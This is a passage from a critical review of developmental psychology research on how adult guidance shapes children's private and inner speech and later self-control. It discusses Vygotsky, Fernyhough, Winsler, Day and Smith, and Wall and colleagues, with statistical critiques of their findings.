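The British psychologist Charles Fernyhough has extended the sequence inwards. In his model, dialogue with other people becomes private speech, private speech becomes "expanded" inner speech, and expanded inner speech becomes "condensed". Here is the same step of the truck puzzle at each stage, again constructed:

| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| External dialogue | Her father asks, "What colour goes next to the purple one?" and she answers, "The white one." |
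| Private speech | She says aloud, "What goes next to purple? White." |
| Expanded inner speech | She silently asks herself the question and answers it. |
| Condensed inner speech | She thinks "white", or simply has a sense that white comes next. |

Expanded inner speech still sounds like a conversation and involves taking turns, while condensed inner speech has lost most of its sound and grammar. Vygotsky thought that in inner speech, people can drop the topic of a sentence because they already know what they are thinking about. He also thought that words take on private associations there that matter more than their public meanings. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough give the example of "interview", which may refer to an appointment next week but also carry worry, hope and the need to prepare. For the girl, "corners" might come to stand for everything her father taught her about starting a jigsaw.

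In a spoken dialogue, one person asks and the other answers, so their points of view come one after the other. Fernyhough proposes that abbreviated, or condensed, inner speech can hold both at once. He treats condensed speech as the normal form of inner speech in adults and thinks that stress or a difficult problem makes it expand again.

Abbreviation may also begin before speech turns inward. Wertsch and colleagues describe "What color do you need next?" as an abbreviated directive, because the mother leaves out the instruction to look at the model. She can do so only once her child knows what they are talking about. In condensed inner speech, the child leaves things out for much the same reason, except that the child is now the only listener.

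Fernyhough's model also separates Vygotsky's theory from Watson's idea that speech just gets quieter. If Watson was right, a child's whispers should contain the same words as her earlier talk, whereas Vygotsky's theory implies that they should be shorter and harder for a stranger to follow. This is difficult to check because researchers often can't make out what a muttering child is saying. Even if they could hear her clearly, they could expect to find fewer traces of her father's wording as her speech became more condensed.

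### Four other explanations

Children might develop useful self-talk without taking over an adult's role. The table compares Wertsch's account with four rivals and gives the prediction that most clearly distinguishes each.

| Explanation | Where useful self-talk comes from | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Taking over the adult's role | The adult guides the child, then leaves more of the guiding to her | She takes over each part of the job as the adult gives it up, including asking the questions |
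| Imitation | She copies phrases she often hears | Phrases she overhears turn up as readily as those an adult used to guide her |
| Language growth | She gets better at talking and uses speech for more purposes | Chatting about a holiday helps as much as guidance with a puzzle, if she learns as much language from it |
| Practice | She finds out for herself what works | Enough time alone with suitable tasks is sufficient, even without earlier guidance |
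| A secure relationship | She trusts her parent and feels safe enough to explore and keep trying | Reliable comfort when she is frightened helps as much as guidance with puzzles |

Imitation easily explains why the girl says "corners first". It explains "What's next? Black" less well, because she adds an answer that her father never gave. In *Conceptual roots of internalization*, Lawrence and Valsiner distinguish theories in which a child receives something ready-made from theories in which she transforms it, and they defend the second kind. The idea that children transform guidance makes Vygotsky's theory more plausible but also harder to refute, because the theory can then explain the girl's speech whether or not she sounds like her father. To make the theory testable, Vygotsky's followers need to predict which parts of the job she will take over, and when, before they listen to her.

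Language growth is difficult to rule out as an explanation because adults who guide children well may also talk to them more. But it is too slow to explain rapid changes. *The Social Nature of Private Speech of Preschoolers During Problem Solving* reports an experiment in which 22 four-year-olds worked on a task while an adult stayed in the room without taking part. The children used more private speech if the adult had collaborated with them beforehand. But they may just have felt more at ease with a collaborative adult, or have half expected an answer. The amount of private speech was also not reliably related to how well they did the task, so the extra talk may not have been guiding them.

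The best evidence for the practice explanation comes from toddlers. In the newsletter of the Laboratory of Comparative Human Cognition, Judy DeLoache and Ann Brown (1979) describe a game in which a parent hid a soft toy at home and the child had to wait a few minutes before fetching it. The children, aged 18 to 30 months, usually went straight to the right place. On some trials, an experimenter secretly moved the toy. Children over two then looked somewhere else 88% of the time, mostly in sensible places, such as under the next cushion. One boy looked in the desk drawer where his toy had been, said "Did Mickey Mouse fall out?" and searched behind the desk. The younger children didn't look anywhere else on more than half of these trials.

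DeLoache and Brown regard this as early self-regulation, since the children noticed that something had gone wrong and tried a reasonable alternative. No adult told them where to look next. In *Vygotsky's Theory of the Higher Psychological Processes*, Van der Veer and van IJzendoorn (1985) argue that Vygotsky was wrong to treat a child's basic mental processes as passive, and the results also support this criticism. However, the parents had taught their children the game, and most two-year-olds have already looked for lost toys with an adult. The study shows that toddlers can correct themselves without immediate guidance, but not that they would do so if no one had ever guided them.

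The effect of practice is also hard to separate from the effect of an adult withdrawing guidance. When the father stops directing his daughter, she can take over his role, but she also gets time to work things out alone. A fair test would compare children who have had equal time alone but different amounts of guidance beforehand.

Susswein, Bibok and Carpendale want to replace internalization with mastery. In their account, the girl becomes more skilled at using language in an activity, and nothing has to move inside her. Valsiner (2007), in *Constructing the Internal Infinity*, replies from the opposite starting point and keeps the distinction between inside and outside. Even if Susswein and colleagues are right, dropping the word "internalization" would not show that the girl could have managed without her father, because mastery can also depend on other people.

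A secure relationship could make any of the other processes work better, because a frightened child is unlikely to listen to hints or persist with a puzzle on her own. Experiments with unfamiliar tutors are useful because a stranger can adjust help to a child's progress but can't form a secure attachment with her in half an hour. If a stranger's guidance changes how the child talks to herself, a secure relationship can't be the whole explanation, although a friendly stranger may still put her at ease.

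The four rival explanations are compatible with one another and with Wertsch's account, and the girl may well learn in all five ways. That fits the moderate reading of "prerequisite" as long as good guidance adds something, but not the strong reading, which requires that no combination of the four rivals would be enough. Practice is the most serious challenge to the strong reading because it is the only explanation in which an adult need not talk to the child or comfort her.

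### The objection from verbal rehearsal

Toddlers may be able to hold the sounds of words in mind before they have any private speech. In Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch's model of working memory, people do this with a "phonological loop", where sounds fade within a second or two unless the person silently repeats them. If holding sounds in mind this way counts as inner speech, toddlers may have inner speech before private speech, which is a problem for Vygotsky's claim that private speech turns into inner speech.

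The objection is most damaging to a strong version of internalization. Arievitch and van der Veer quote Vygotsky's colleague Aleksei Leontiev, who held that internalization creates the inner plane rather than moving an activity onto an existing one. If toddlers can already hold words silently, at least part of that plane exists before private speech does.

In their reply, Alderson-Day and Fernyhough distinguish holding words in mind from using them for self-control. A girl who repeats "white, white, white" while she searches a pile is remembering a colour, but when she asks "what's next?", she is using words to decide what to do. Winsler notes that in Baddeley and Hitch's model, inner speech serves only to hold words in mind.

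Some evidence suggests that children can hold words in mind well before they use them as a tool. Children generally start turning pictures into words to remember them at around seven, when they begin to confuse pictures whose names sound alike. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough describe a study in which this confusion was greater among children who used more self-regulatory private speech on the Tower of London, a planning puzzle with rings and poles. This suggests that using words to remember and using them to plan develop together, although general language growth could also explain the link.

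Studies of adults make it harder to separate speech that helps memory from speech that controls behaviour. Winsler describes experiments in which people switched between tasks much more slowly when a simple verbal task blocked their inner speech. He concludes that inner speech helps people call up their goals, but they may also have had trouble remembering which task came next. The girl's "white, white, white" is ambiguous in the same way, because it keeps the colour in her memory and also keeps her from picking up the red square. If toddlers' rehearsal already helps them control their behaviour a little, adult guidance would extend a form of self-control that they had begun to develop without it.

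## Do better-guided children talk to themselves differently?

If children's private speech develops from an adult's guidance, children who get better guidance should talk to themselves in more useful ways. Seven studies published since 1992 have tested this fairly directly. In most of them, researchers watched a mother help her child with a task, or asked her how she usually treats the child, and recorded what the child said while working alone.

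*Maternal parenting style and self-regulatory private speech content use in preschool children* (Wall, Mulvihill and colleagues, 2024) describes a consensus in earlier studies that responsive mothers who exert little control have children with more sophisticated private speech. The individual results are less consistent. Researchers have defined sophisticated speech in several ways, and a child can do well by one definition and badly by another.

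### What more self-talk could mean

The simplest measure of children's self-talk is how much of it there is, but a low count is ambiguous. A child who hardly speaks during a jigsaw may be thinking silently, finding the puzzle easy, or completely lost.

How much children talk to themselves depends partly on how difficult the task is. Duncan and Pratt (1997) found that 40 five- and six-year-olds used more private speech on hard or unfamiliar items than on easy or familiar ones. Mulvihill, Matthews and colleagues, in *Task difficulty and private speech in typically developing and at-risk preschool children*, expect audible speech about the task mostly within the zone of proximal development, where the task is neither easy nor hopelessly hard. So as a child gets better at something, her audible self-talk should first increase and then fade.

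The numbers below are invented, but they follow that pattern:

| How hard the puzzle is for the child | Audible remarks about the puzzle | Whispers and mutters |
|---|---|---|
| Far too hard | 2 | 0 |
| Hard but within reach | 10 | 2 |
| Nearly mastered | 4 | 6 |
| Easy | 1 | 1 |

Suppose good guidance moves every child down one row. A child who starts in the top row then makes eight more audible remarks, a child in the second row makes six fewer, and a child in the third makes three fewer. Guidance has helped all three, but if a researcher tests one child from each row, their combined total falls by only one remark (8 − 6 − 3 = −1). With an easier puzzle or older children, she would conclude that good guidance reduces self-talk.

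A child who talks a lot may also be late in moving from audible speech to whispers and silent thought. Winsler describes a study that followed preschoolers with and without behaviour problems for three years. Between the ages of 3 and 6, children typically talked to themselves less over time, whispered or muttered a larger share of their private speech, and got more items right in silence. Children who followed this pattern did better on the tasks, and their parents and teachers reported better behaviour. Mulvihill and colleagues compared 52 typically developing three- and four-year-olds with 25 who had attention or language difficulties, and found that the second group's private speech was less internalized. *Children Perform Tasks Better When They Talk to Themselves* (2008), an article in the university magazine Mason Spirit, reports that children with behaviour problems tend to talk to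 themselves more than other children.

Some differences in how much children talk to themselves may have little to do with skill. In *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*, researchers recorded children and adults playing a computer game. They found only weak, non-significant links between how much the children talked to themselves and how well they explored. They point out that a talkative child may just be more absorbed in the game. What the children said seemed to matter more, as those who used a larger share of their private speech to state goals tended to achieve more in the game (r = 0.8), although this result comes from only ten children.

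The presence of other people may also affect how much children talk to themselves. *The Social Nature of Private Speech of Preschoolers During Problem Solving* treats private speech as partly an indirect appeal to anyone nearby who might help. If that is right, children with responsive mothers may talk more when an adult is in the room, because they are used to getting an answer.

Parents can also affect how much children talk to themselves simply by allowing it. Wall and colleagues cite a 2006 study in which mothers who described themselves as authoritative, meaning warm but firm, were more likely to let their children talk to themselves without reacting or joining in. Their children might practice private speech more even if these mothers guided them no better than other mothers did.

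Because the amount of private speech is so hard to interpret, researchers also look at the kind. They often measure how much of it is about the task and how much the child whispers or mutters, which they call "partially internalized" speech. The two measures can disagree, as when a girl who says "corners first" out loud scores high on relevance but low on internalization. Anyone who waits until after seeing the results to choose which measure counts as maturity can interpret almost any result as support for Vygotsky.

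### Mothers who step back

Two early studies scored parents' help move by move, much as Wood and Middleton had done with the pyramid. Behrend, Rosengren and Perlmutter published the first in 1992, on parents' interactive style and private speech. In 1995, Berk and Spuhl studied four- and five-year-olds and also rated the mothers' general style.

According to Wall and colleagues, Berk and Spuhl found that children of responsive, less controlling mothers used more task-relevant and more internalized private speech. Children of negative, controlling mothers used more irrelevant speech and had internalized less of their private speech. Berk and Spuhl also had the children do the tasks several times. Winsler reports that as the children improved, they spoke aloud less and whispered or worked silently more. Repeating the tasks helps researchers tell whether a quiet child has mastered the task or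 has not yet got started.

The link between authoritative mothering and internalized speech held for the four-year-olds but not for the five-year-olds. Perhaps good guidance speeds up a change that nearly all children have made by five. Or the best-guided five-year-olds may already think silently, which recordings can't capture.

Guidance may matter equally at both ages. Suppose, to use made-up figures, that the correlation is 0.45 among 20 four-year-olds and 0.30 among 20 five-year-olds. The first is just statistically significant and the second is not, but the gap between two groups this small could easily be due to chance. To show that guidance matters more at four, researchers would have to test the difference between the two correlations.

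Wall and colleagues did not find the link in their own sample of three- to five-year-olds. They measured internalization by the amount and share of private speech that listeners could not understand, and the correlations with authoritative parenting were close to zero (0.06 for the amount and 0.12 for the share). They suggest that the wide age range may have hidden an effect at age four. That is possible, but they had only 28 four-year-olds, enough to detect only a fairly strong link. Unintelligible speech is also a poor measure of internalization in three-year-olds, who can be hard to understand even at normal volume.

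The result most directly relevant to scaffolding comes from Winsler's 1998 study of boys with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and typically developing children. Each mother built something out of Lego with her child, who then did a selective attention task alone. Among the typically developing children, the mother's withdrawal during the Lego session was the strongest positive predictor of whispered and muttered speech during the attention task.

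This result is encouraging for Vygotsky's followers because the child did the second task alone, and it differed from the one the mother had helped with. In Pacifici's experiment, well-adjusted help improved performance only on a similar puzzle. If a mother's stepping back is linked to how her child approaches a different task, the child may be learning something more general than where the pieces go.

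But as in Wertsch's truck puzzle study, the mothers may have stepped back because their children were already doing well, and such children would probably do well on the attention task anyway. Stepping back also doesn't by itself make a mother's help contingent on her child's progress, since she might stop helping because she is bored.

### Controlling mothers and talkative children

The findings in *Mother–Child Interaction, Private Speech, and Task Performance in Preschool Children* (Winsler, Diaz and colleagues, 1999) are harder to fit into the consensus. The researchers divided 40 preschoolers into an at-risk group and a matched comparison group, based on how impulsive, inattentive and hyperactive their teachers rated them. Each child did a magnet-board puzzle once with their mother and once alone.

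The mothers of the at-risk children regulated them more, used more negative control, praised them less and physically withdrew less as the session went on. Yet when these children worked on the puzzle alone, they used more audible, task-relevant private speech than the comparison children, the opposite of what we would expect if poor guidance led to poor self-talk. They also did no worse on the puzzle and paid attention just as well.

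This has at least three possible explanations. The at-risk children may have been late to internalize their speech, so that they said aloud what the others whispered or thought. This would fit Vygotsky's theory, and so would the finding that at-risk children who used more partially internalized speech did better on the puzzle. Or the at-risk children may have found the puzzle harder and had to talk themselves through it to do as well as the others. Third, their mothers' controlling style may not have harmed their self-talk.

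The study doesn't show which of these explanations is right. If the comparison children had talked more about the puzzle, researchers would probably have taken that as support for Vygotsky too. The similar results on the puzzle don't show this either, because with only 40 children the researchers could easily have missed a moderate difference in performance.

The two groups of children behaved and spoke much the same while working *with* their mothers, so the at-risk children's mothers were probably not reacting to anything unusual their children did during the session. These mothers may have been used to stepping in because of how their children behaved at home, or their control may have kept the children on task. Either way, an observer of this session alone would miss much of the reason for the mothers' behaviour.

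Winsler and colleagues also found that the links between what the mothers did, what the children said and how well the children performed mostly differed between the two groups. The withdrawal finding in the ADHD study is likewise for one group, the typically developing children. If guidance does affect self-talk, it may affect the children whom adults find hardest to guide differently from the rest.

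### Help from an experimenter

A mother and her child share a home, a way of talking and many of their genes. Winsler, Diaz and Montero reduced this overlap between helper and child in 1997 by having an experimenter give the help, and they followed the children from one item of a task to the next.

Comparing a child with herself is useful because her family background and vocabulary stay the same throughout the session. If she talks to herself on the fifth item but not on the eighth, her mother's reading to her every night can't explain the difference. Winsler reports that such studies also find that self-talk rises and then falls as a child masters a task.

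An experimenter who follows the contingency rule helps more after a failure, and a child who has just failed is also more likely to talk to herself, so help and self-talk will be correlated even if neither affects the other. To test whether help affects self-talk, researchers would have to vary the help on items that are equally hard for the child.

### Sensitivity, directiveness and a locked box

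Day and Smith (2019), in *Maternal behaviors in toddlerhood as predictors of children's private speech in preschool*, waited much longer between measuring the guidance and measuring the speech. They recruited 140 mothers with children aged 30 to 36 months, filmed two free-play sessions, and rated how sensitive and directive each mother was. About two and a half years later, 116 of the pairs came back.

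According to Science Trends, the researchers then locked some toys in a clear box, gave the child a ring of keys, none of which fitted, and left the room. After four minutes they returned and apologised for forgetting the right key. They sorted what the child had said into four kinds: speech too quiet to understand, speech about something else, complaints about how hard the box was to open, and other remarks about opening it, which they called "facilitative".

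Neither sensitivity nor directiveness predicted any of the four kinds by itself, which surprised the researchers. They had expected more facilitative speech from children whose mothers were more sensitive and less directive. What they found was an interaction, which means that the effect of one thing depends on the level of another. In a standard statistical model, it is the last term:

speech = a + b × sensitivity + c × directiveness + d × (sensitivity × directiveness)

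In this model, the effect of directiveness on children's facilitative speech is c + d × sensitivity. Since d was negative, the effect decreased as sensitivity increased. Among highly sensitive mothers, the less directive ones had children who used more facilitative speech. Directiveness made no clear difference among less sensitive mothers.

The result makes sense if children need both good guidance and room to use it. But if directiveness had mattered only among *insensitive* mothers, that would have made sense too, because sensitivity might protect children from too much control.

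The researchers also ran 12 tests, checking two separate effects and one interaction for each of four kinds of speech. If parenting had nothing to do with private speech and the tests were independent, there would still be a 46% chance of at least one significant result. The researchers had predicted roughly this combination in advance, which makes it more credible than a pattern they noticed only afterward, but it still needs to be repeated with another group of children.

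The box task had the advantage that the child was alone, so she was less likely to be seeking an adult's help. But the word "facilitative" is too strong, because no key could open the box. A girl who says "try the little one" is still working on the problem, but her plan can't succeed. The task may show whether she can keep going without getting upset, but not whether her self-talk helps her solve anything.

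### Planning a Duplo house

Wall and colleagues looked more closely at what children say. They tested 70 children in Brisbane, aged between 3 years 3 months and 5 years 9 months. Each child watched a researcher build a ten-piece Duplo garden, then tried to build it alone from a finished model. The children then did the same with a fifteen-piece house. Each set included a few extra pieces that didn't belong.

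The mothers did not take part in the building. They filled in a questionnaire about how often they used various parenting practices, which gave each of them separate scores for authoritative, authoritarian (strict and cold) and permissive parenting. The researchers sorted the children's intelligible remarks about the task into three kinds:

- Forethought covers plans and motivation, such as "time to do the roof" and "I love Duplo".
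- Performance covers instructions and observations during the work, such as "put it here" and "it's a clock".
- Self-reflection covers judgements and reactions, such as "that's not right" and "ooh yeah".

Every child used some private speech, on average between five and six utterances a minute. Forethought was much rarer, at less than one a minute. These are its correlations with authoritative parenting, alongside those for the other kinds of speech, after the researchers adjusted for age and sex:

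| Kind of private speech | Amount per minute | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought | 0.24 (p = 0.045) | 0.31 (p = 0.014) |
| Performance | 0.02 | −0.22 |
| Self-reflection | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Irrelevant to the task | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Unintelligible | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| All private speech | 0.06 | 0.11 |

Only the two forethought results were statistically significant, and both are modest. A correlation of 0.31 means that differences in authoritative parenting are associated with about 10% of the variation in the children's forethought rankings, and a correlation of 0.24 means about 6%.

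Wall and colleagues also tested the other two parenting styles and the children's social speech. With 14 measures of speech and three of parenting, their main table holds 42 correlations. A result counts as significant at the usual level if chance alone would produce one at least that strong less than 5% of the time. So if parenting style had no connection with any of these kinds of speech, one would still expect about two significant results:

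42 × 0.05 = 2.1

Two results were significant at the 5% level. If the tests were independent, the probability of getting two or more by chance would be about 63%. A common correction for multiple testing divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.0012 here, and neither result comes close to meeting it.

However, the tests are not independent. Social and private speech together make up all of a child's speech, so a larger share of one means a smaller share of the other. A child who makes many forethought remarks per minute will often have a high share of them too. This overlap doesn't change the expected number of false positives, but it makes them cluster, so one sample might contain none and another four or five. The 63% figure is therefore only a rough guide, and the correction is stricter than it needs to be.

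The amount and the share of forethought are two ways of scoring the same remarks, so the two results are closer to one finding than to two. Chance could therefore produce both more easily than it could produce two independent results.

None of this shows that the link is false. Wall and colleagues had good reason to be interested in forethought, because earlier research had found that preschoolers who used more of it built more accurately. If they had predicted this link and tested only that, a p-value of 0.014 would be respectable evidence. But they set out to explore all three kinds of speech, so the result is better treated as a prediction for the next study to test.

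Permissive parenting had a correlation of −0.24 with the amount of forethought (p = 0.053). The correlation for authoritative parenting was the same size but positive, and it was statistically significant. This difference in significance matters little, since the two correlations are equally strong. The permissive score is unreliable, because mothers' answers to its eight questions were only weakly related.

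The children's remarks pose another problem for the Vygotskian interpretation. A father might well say "Put it here" while helping with Duplo, but the remark belongs to the performance category, which had no significant link with authoritative parenting. "I love Duplo" counts as forethought but sounds more like enthusiasm than planning. Children from warm, encouraging homes may say such things because they are cheerful and confident, whether or not anyone has taught them to plan. Wall and colleagues suggest that authoritative mothers expose their children to more planning and motivational talk, but they did not record the mothers talking, so they could not check whether the children's remarks resembled their mothers'.

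The sample also included few mothers who said they were doing badly. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average authoritative score was 4.18 and the lowest was 3.32. Most of the families were fairly well off, and some mothers may have given the answers they thought they should. So the study mainly compared children whose mothers reported good parenting with children whose mothers reported very good parenting. A more varied group might show a stronger link. The questionnaire also did not measure neglect, the kind of parenting most relevant to the claim that adult guidance is a prerequisite.

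If the link is real, it fits the weak reading of "prerequisite" quite well, because authoritative parenting was associated with what children said but not with how much. It fits the moderate reading only if the extra forethought helps them.

### Comparing the studies

The seven studies measured different kinds of guidance and different features of children's speech:

| Study | Who took part | Guidance | Private speech | Result |
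|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behrend, Rosengren and Perlmutter, 1992 | Parents and children | Parents' style of helping, scored move by move | Use of private speech | One of the studies behind the consensus that responsive, less controlling help goes with more mature speech |
| Berk and Spuhl, 1995 | Mothers and children aged 4 to 5 | Scaffolding and general style | Relevance and internalization over repeated sessions | Responsive mothering went with more mature speech; the link with internalization held at 4 but not at 5 |
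| Winsler, Diaz and Montero, 1997 | Young children and an experimenter | Experimenter's help | Speech from item to item | Speech peaked when the task was hard and faded with mastery |
| Winsler, 1998 | Boys with ADHD and typically developing children, with their mothers | Control and withdrawal during Lego building | Relevance and internalization on a later attention task | Withdrawal was the strongest predictor of internalized speech in typically developing children |
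| Winsler and colleagues, 1999 | 40 preschoolers, some with behaviour problems, and their mothers | Control, praise and withdrawal during a puzzle | Speech while doing the puzzle alone | At-risk children had more controlling mothers but used more audible, task-relevant speech |
| Day and Smith, 2019 | 116 mother-child pairs | Sensitivity and directiveness in free play | Four kinds of speech in front of a locked box, about 2.5 years later | No separate effects; low directiveness went with more facilitative speech when sensitivity was high |
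| Wall and colleagues, 2024 | 70 children aged 3 to 5 and their mothers | Questionnaire on parenting style | Content of speech during Duplo building | Authoritative parenting correlated with forethought at 0.24 (amount) and 0.31 (share) |

The findings about control are the most consistent. In the studies by Berk and Spuhl, Winsler in 1998, and Day and Smith, children did better on some measure of private speech when their mothers controlled them less or stepped back more, at least under some conditions, though the measure varied. Day and Smith found the link with audible speech about the task. In a 1999 study, however, at-risk children used more of this kind of speech when their mothers were more controlling.

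These disagreements are hard to weigh because the samples are small. If the true correlation between good guidance and some feature of private speech were 0.2, researchers would need about 194 children to have an 80% chance of detecting it, far more than any of the three latest studies had. A study of 70 children would usually miss it. An estimate from a study that size would have to be about 0.24 or higher to be significant, so the significant results would exaggerate the link. Winsler attributes the small samples in this field to the work of recording, transcribing and coding every utterance.

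He also offers some evidence that a single session measures something lasting. When he and his colleagues tested preschoolers on two tasks, and again six months later, the children who used a lot of one kind of self-talk on one occasion tended to do so on the others. But he warns against judging a child's stage of development from one task on one day. A study more or less has to do this when it treats internalized speech in a single session as a sign of maturity.

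Newer research has mostly taken up other questions. In *Private speech among children with intellectual disabilities*, Niu, Yoshimura and colleagues (2025) recorded 20 children during a selective attention task because researchers knew little about how such children talk to themselves. The 2026 game study compared children with adults.

### Who is influencing whom?

Even if larger studies confirmed these links, they would not show that guidance improves self-talk, because children's self-talk may also affect how adults treat them. Wall and colleagues point out that a child who says "I can do this" may draw warmth and freedom from her mother, while one who says "this is too hard" may draw more control.

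McDonough and Thompson (2020), in *Children's Emergent Epistemology*, recorded preschoolers' talk during a fishing task and compared it with their parents' language about achievement. They suggest that parents and children influence each other. For example, a father's praise for planning may lead his daughter to plan aloud, and hearing her do it may encourage him to talk about plans more.

A third factor could also explain the link between parents' guidance and children's self-talk, even if neither affects the other. It could be how much the parents talk, or it could be the child's temperament, since calm children may be easier to guide and better at talking themselves through a puzzle. Parents and children also share genes, which could affect how both use language and control themselves.

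Day and Smith observed mothers playing with their children at two and a half and recorded what the children said during a locked-box task at five, so the children's later speech can't have affected how their mothers played with them. But a toddler who kept wandering off may have made her mother more directive, and the same child may have been more easily distracted at five. Matching children for age or social class would not rule out that explanation.

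These problems can also make guidance look less effective than it is. Suppose a father gives his most careful help to the daughter who struggles and mostly leaves her more capable sister alone. The struggling daughter may still have weaker self-talk than her sister, even if his help improved it. A researcher who compared the sisters would conclude that his help was useless, or even harmful.

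## Does guidance improve later self-control, and is self-talk the route?

Vygotsky's theory implies that adult guidance gives children useful private speech, which then improves their self-control. If private speech did nothing, good guidance might still help children, but not for the reason he gave. Most long-term studies don't measure private speech. They rate how parents help a toddler, then test the child's executive function months or years later.

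### Guidance and later executive function

In *From External Regulation to Self-Regulation* (2010), Annie Bernier, Stephanie Carlson and Natasha Whipple observed 80 mothers with their children when the children were 12 to 15 months old, then tested the children at 18 and 26 months. They rated the mothers' sensitivity, autonomy support and "mind-mindedness", the tendency to treat a baby as someone with thoughts and wishes ("you want the red one, don't you?"). Autonomy support was the best predictor of the children's executive function, even after the researchers allowed for the mothers' education and the children's general cognitive ability.

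Later summaries differ on whether sensitivity also predicted how well the children handled conflicting responses at 26 months. Zebdi, Goyet and colleagues (2016) report in *Psychological Disorders and Ecological Factors Affect the Development of Executive Functions* that it did. Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2018) report in *Quality of Maternal Parenting of 9-Month-Old Infants Predicts Executive Function Performance* that only autonomy support did. Both could be right if sensitivity predicts the scores by itself but adds nothing once autonomy support is in the model.

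"Autonomy support" in this research is closer to scaffolding than its name suggests. *Parent Provision of Choice Is a Key Component of Autonomy Support* (Castelo, Meuwissen and colleagues, 2022) used a coding scheme from Bernier's group with 366 American preschoolers. Each child spent ten minutes with a parent on jigsaws slightly too hard to do alone. After adjusting for age, the study found a correlation of 0.31 between overall autonomy support and the children's executive function.

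The separate ratings are more informative. Adapting help to the child's needs, the rating closest to contingency, correlated with executive function at 0.27. The correlation was 0.14 for hints and encouragement, and 0.34 for letting the child choose and following her pace. When Castelo and colleagues put all three ratings into one model, only the choice rating still predicted executive function. This fits poorly with the contingency rule, but it is consistent with the idea that the adult has to leave part of the job to the child. The ranking may not mean much, though, because a parent who adapts help well will often do so by leaving a choice to the child.

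The bigger problem is that the researchers measured the parents and children at about the same time and controlled only for age. A father may let his daughter choose because she can already plan and wait. Child & Family Blog's *How a parent helps a child with a puzzle* (2017) describes a study of 117 English three- and four-year-olds that raises the same doubt. In that study, how parents responded to a child's successes and difficulties was related to executive function separately from how stressful their parenting was.

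Studies that follow children over time give better evidence on this point. Stuart Hammond and colleagues (2012) tested 82 children at ages two, three and four. Children whose parents scaffolded a puzzle better at age three had better executive function a year later. Zebdi and colleagues also describe a study by Claire Hughes and Rosie Ensor, in which mothers' scaffolding predicted the growth of executive function between ages two and four better than the mothers' own example did. If children learned self-control mainly by imitating their parents, we would expect the mothers' example to be the better predictor.

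*Parental behaviours predicting early childhood executive functions* (Valcan, Davis and Pino-Pasternak, 2018), a meta-analysis of 42 studies of children up to the age of eight, gives the clearest estimate of the link's size. Parents' "cognitive" behaviour, which includes scaffolding and autonomy support, had an average correlation of 0.20 with children's executive function. The correlation was 0.25 for positive behaviour, such as warmth, and −0.22 for negative behaviour, such as intrusiveness.

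A correlation of 0.20 is small. If scores follow a bell curve, a child with better-than-average guidance has about a 56% chance of better-than-average executive function, where 50% would mean no link. Scaffolding and similar kinds of guidance were also no more strongly linked to executive function than warmth was, although Vygotsky's followers would expect help with thinking to matter more. The link with cognitive behaviour was stronger in younger children, while the links with positive and negative behaviour hardly changed with age, which slightly favours their view.

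Guidance may also begin to matter before children can repeat it to themselves. Cheng and colleagues observed mothers in Beijing with their nine-month-old babies. The mothers who commented more aptly on what their babies were thinking or feeling had children with better inhibitory control at two and three, and the mothers who encouraged more autonomy had children who waited better at three. The mothers' sensitivity predicted neither outcome. Perhaps these mothers kept talking this way until their children were old enough to use it, but their early comments could also have helped by some route other than self-talk.

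One such route is a secure relationship. In a 2012 follow-up by Bernier's group, the effect of parenting on executive function disappeared once the researchers added the child's attachment security to the model. Cheng and colleagues take this to mean that good parenting may work by making children secure.

### Does self-talk help children perform?

One way to test the other half of the chain is to give children a hard puzzle, count their remarks, and see who does best. Fernyhough and Fradley did this in *Private Speech on an Executive Task* (2005) with 46 English children aged five and six. They used the Tower of London, here three coloured balls on three pegs of different lengths. The child moves one ball at a time until her set matches a model. The puzzles range in difficulty from two moves to five. Each child did four puzzles, then four more a week later, and the experimenter told them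 they could talk aloud if they liked.

As in earlier studies, the children talked most on puzzles of medium difficulty. But so did those talking to the experimenter, which suggests that moderately hard puzzles encourage talk in general. The links between self-talk in the first session and performance were as follows, after the researchers adjusted for age and how much the children talked to others:

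| Self-talk in the first session | Time taken, same day | Puzzle score, same day | Time taken, a week later | Puzzle score, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audible and about the task | −0.38 | 0.17 | −0.06 | 0.09 |
| Whispers, mutters and lip movements | −0.09 | 0.34 | −0.03 | −0.04 |

Only the −0.38 and the 0.34 were statistically significant. Children who talked aloud more finished faster, and children who whispered more solved more, but neither habit was linked to doing better the following week.

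The link with speed may partly be an artefact, because Fernyhough and Fradley measured self-talk in remarks per minute. Suppose two girls each make ten remarks during a task, and one finishes in two minutes while the other takes five. The faster girl scores five remarks a minute and the slower girl two, so self-talk appears to go with speed even though both said the same amount. Fernyhough and Fradley also counted social speech per minute, so adjusting for it would remove some of this distortion, but probably not all.

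Their figures for individual puzzles look worse for self-talk. These success rates follow from the percentages they give for the first session, where success means solving a puzzle in the fewest possible moves without breaking the rules:

| Puzzle | Children who talked to themselves about it | Silent children |
|---|---|---|
| 2 moves | 67% (8 of 12) | 97% (30 of 31) |
| 3 moves | 77% (20 of 26) | 93% (13 of 14) |
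| 4 moves | 74% (20 of 27) | 88% (14 of 16) |
| 5 moves | 48% (12 of 25) | 60% (12 of 20) |

Silent children did better at every level. Children talk when they are stuck, so this doesn't show that talking does harm. Some of the silent children were probably also using inner speech.

Preventing children from talking to themselves is a better test. In one experiment that Alderson-Day and Fernyhough describe, children did the Tower of London while repeating a word aloud, which makes even silent self-talk hard. They solved fewer puzzles than when they worked normally or tapped a foot, which is also distracting but leaves speech free. Performance fell most among the children who usually talked to themselves most. These effects appeared only when the experimenters had told the children to plan ahead.

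This experiment is the best evidence that self-directed speech helps with planning. It also suggests why some studies find no effect, since a child who tries one move after another without planning has little use for speech. The experiment can't separate private speech from inner speech, because repeating a word interferes with both. It also doesn't show that talking through a puzzle improves self-control later. Other researchers have found the same loss of performance in typically developing children but could not always rule out that doing two things at once caused it.

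A similar experiment with adults, *The Neural Mechanisms of Private Speech in Second Language Learners' Oral Production* (2025), found that people who normally talked to themselves while preparing to speak a second language produced fewer words when researchers stopped them from doing so. But rehearsing words obviously helps with a speaking task, so this result is weaker evidence about self-control.

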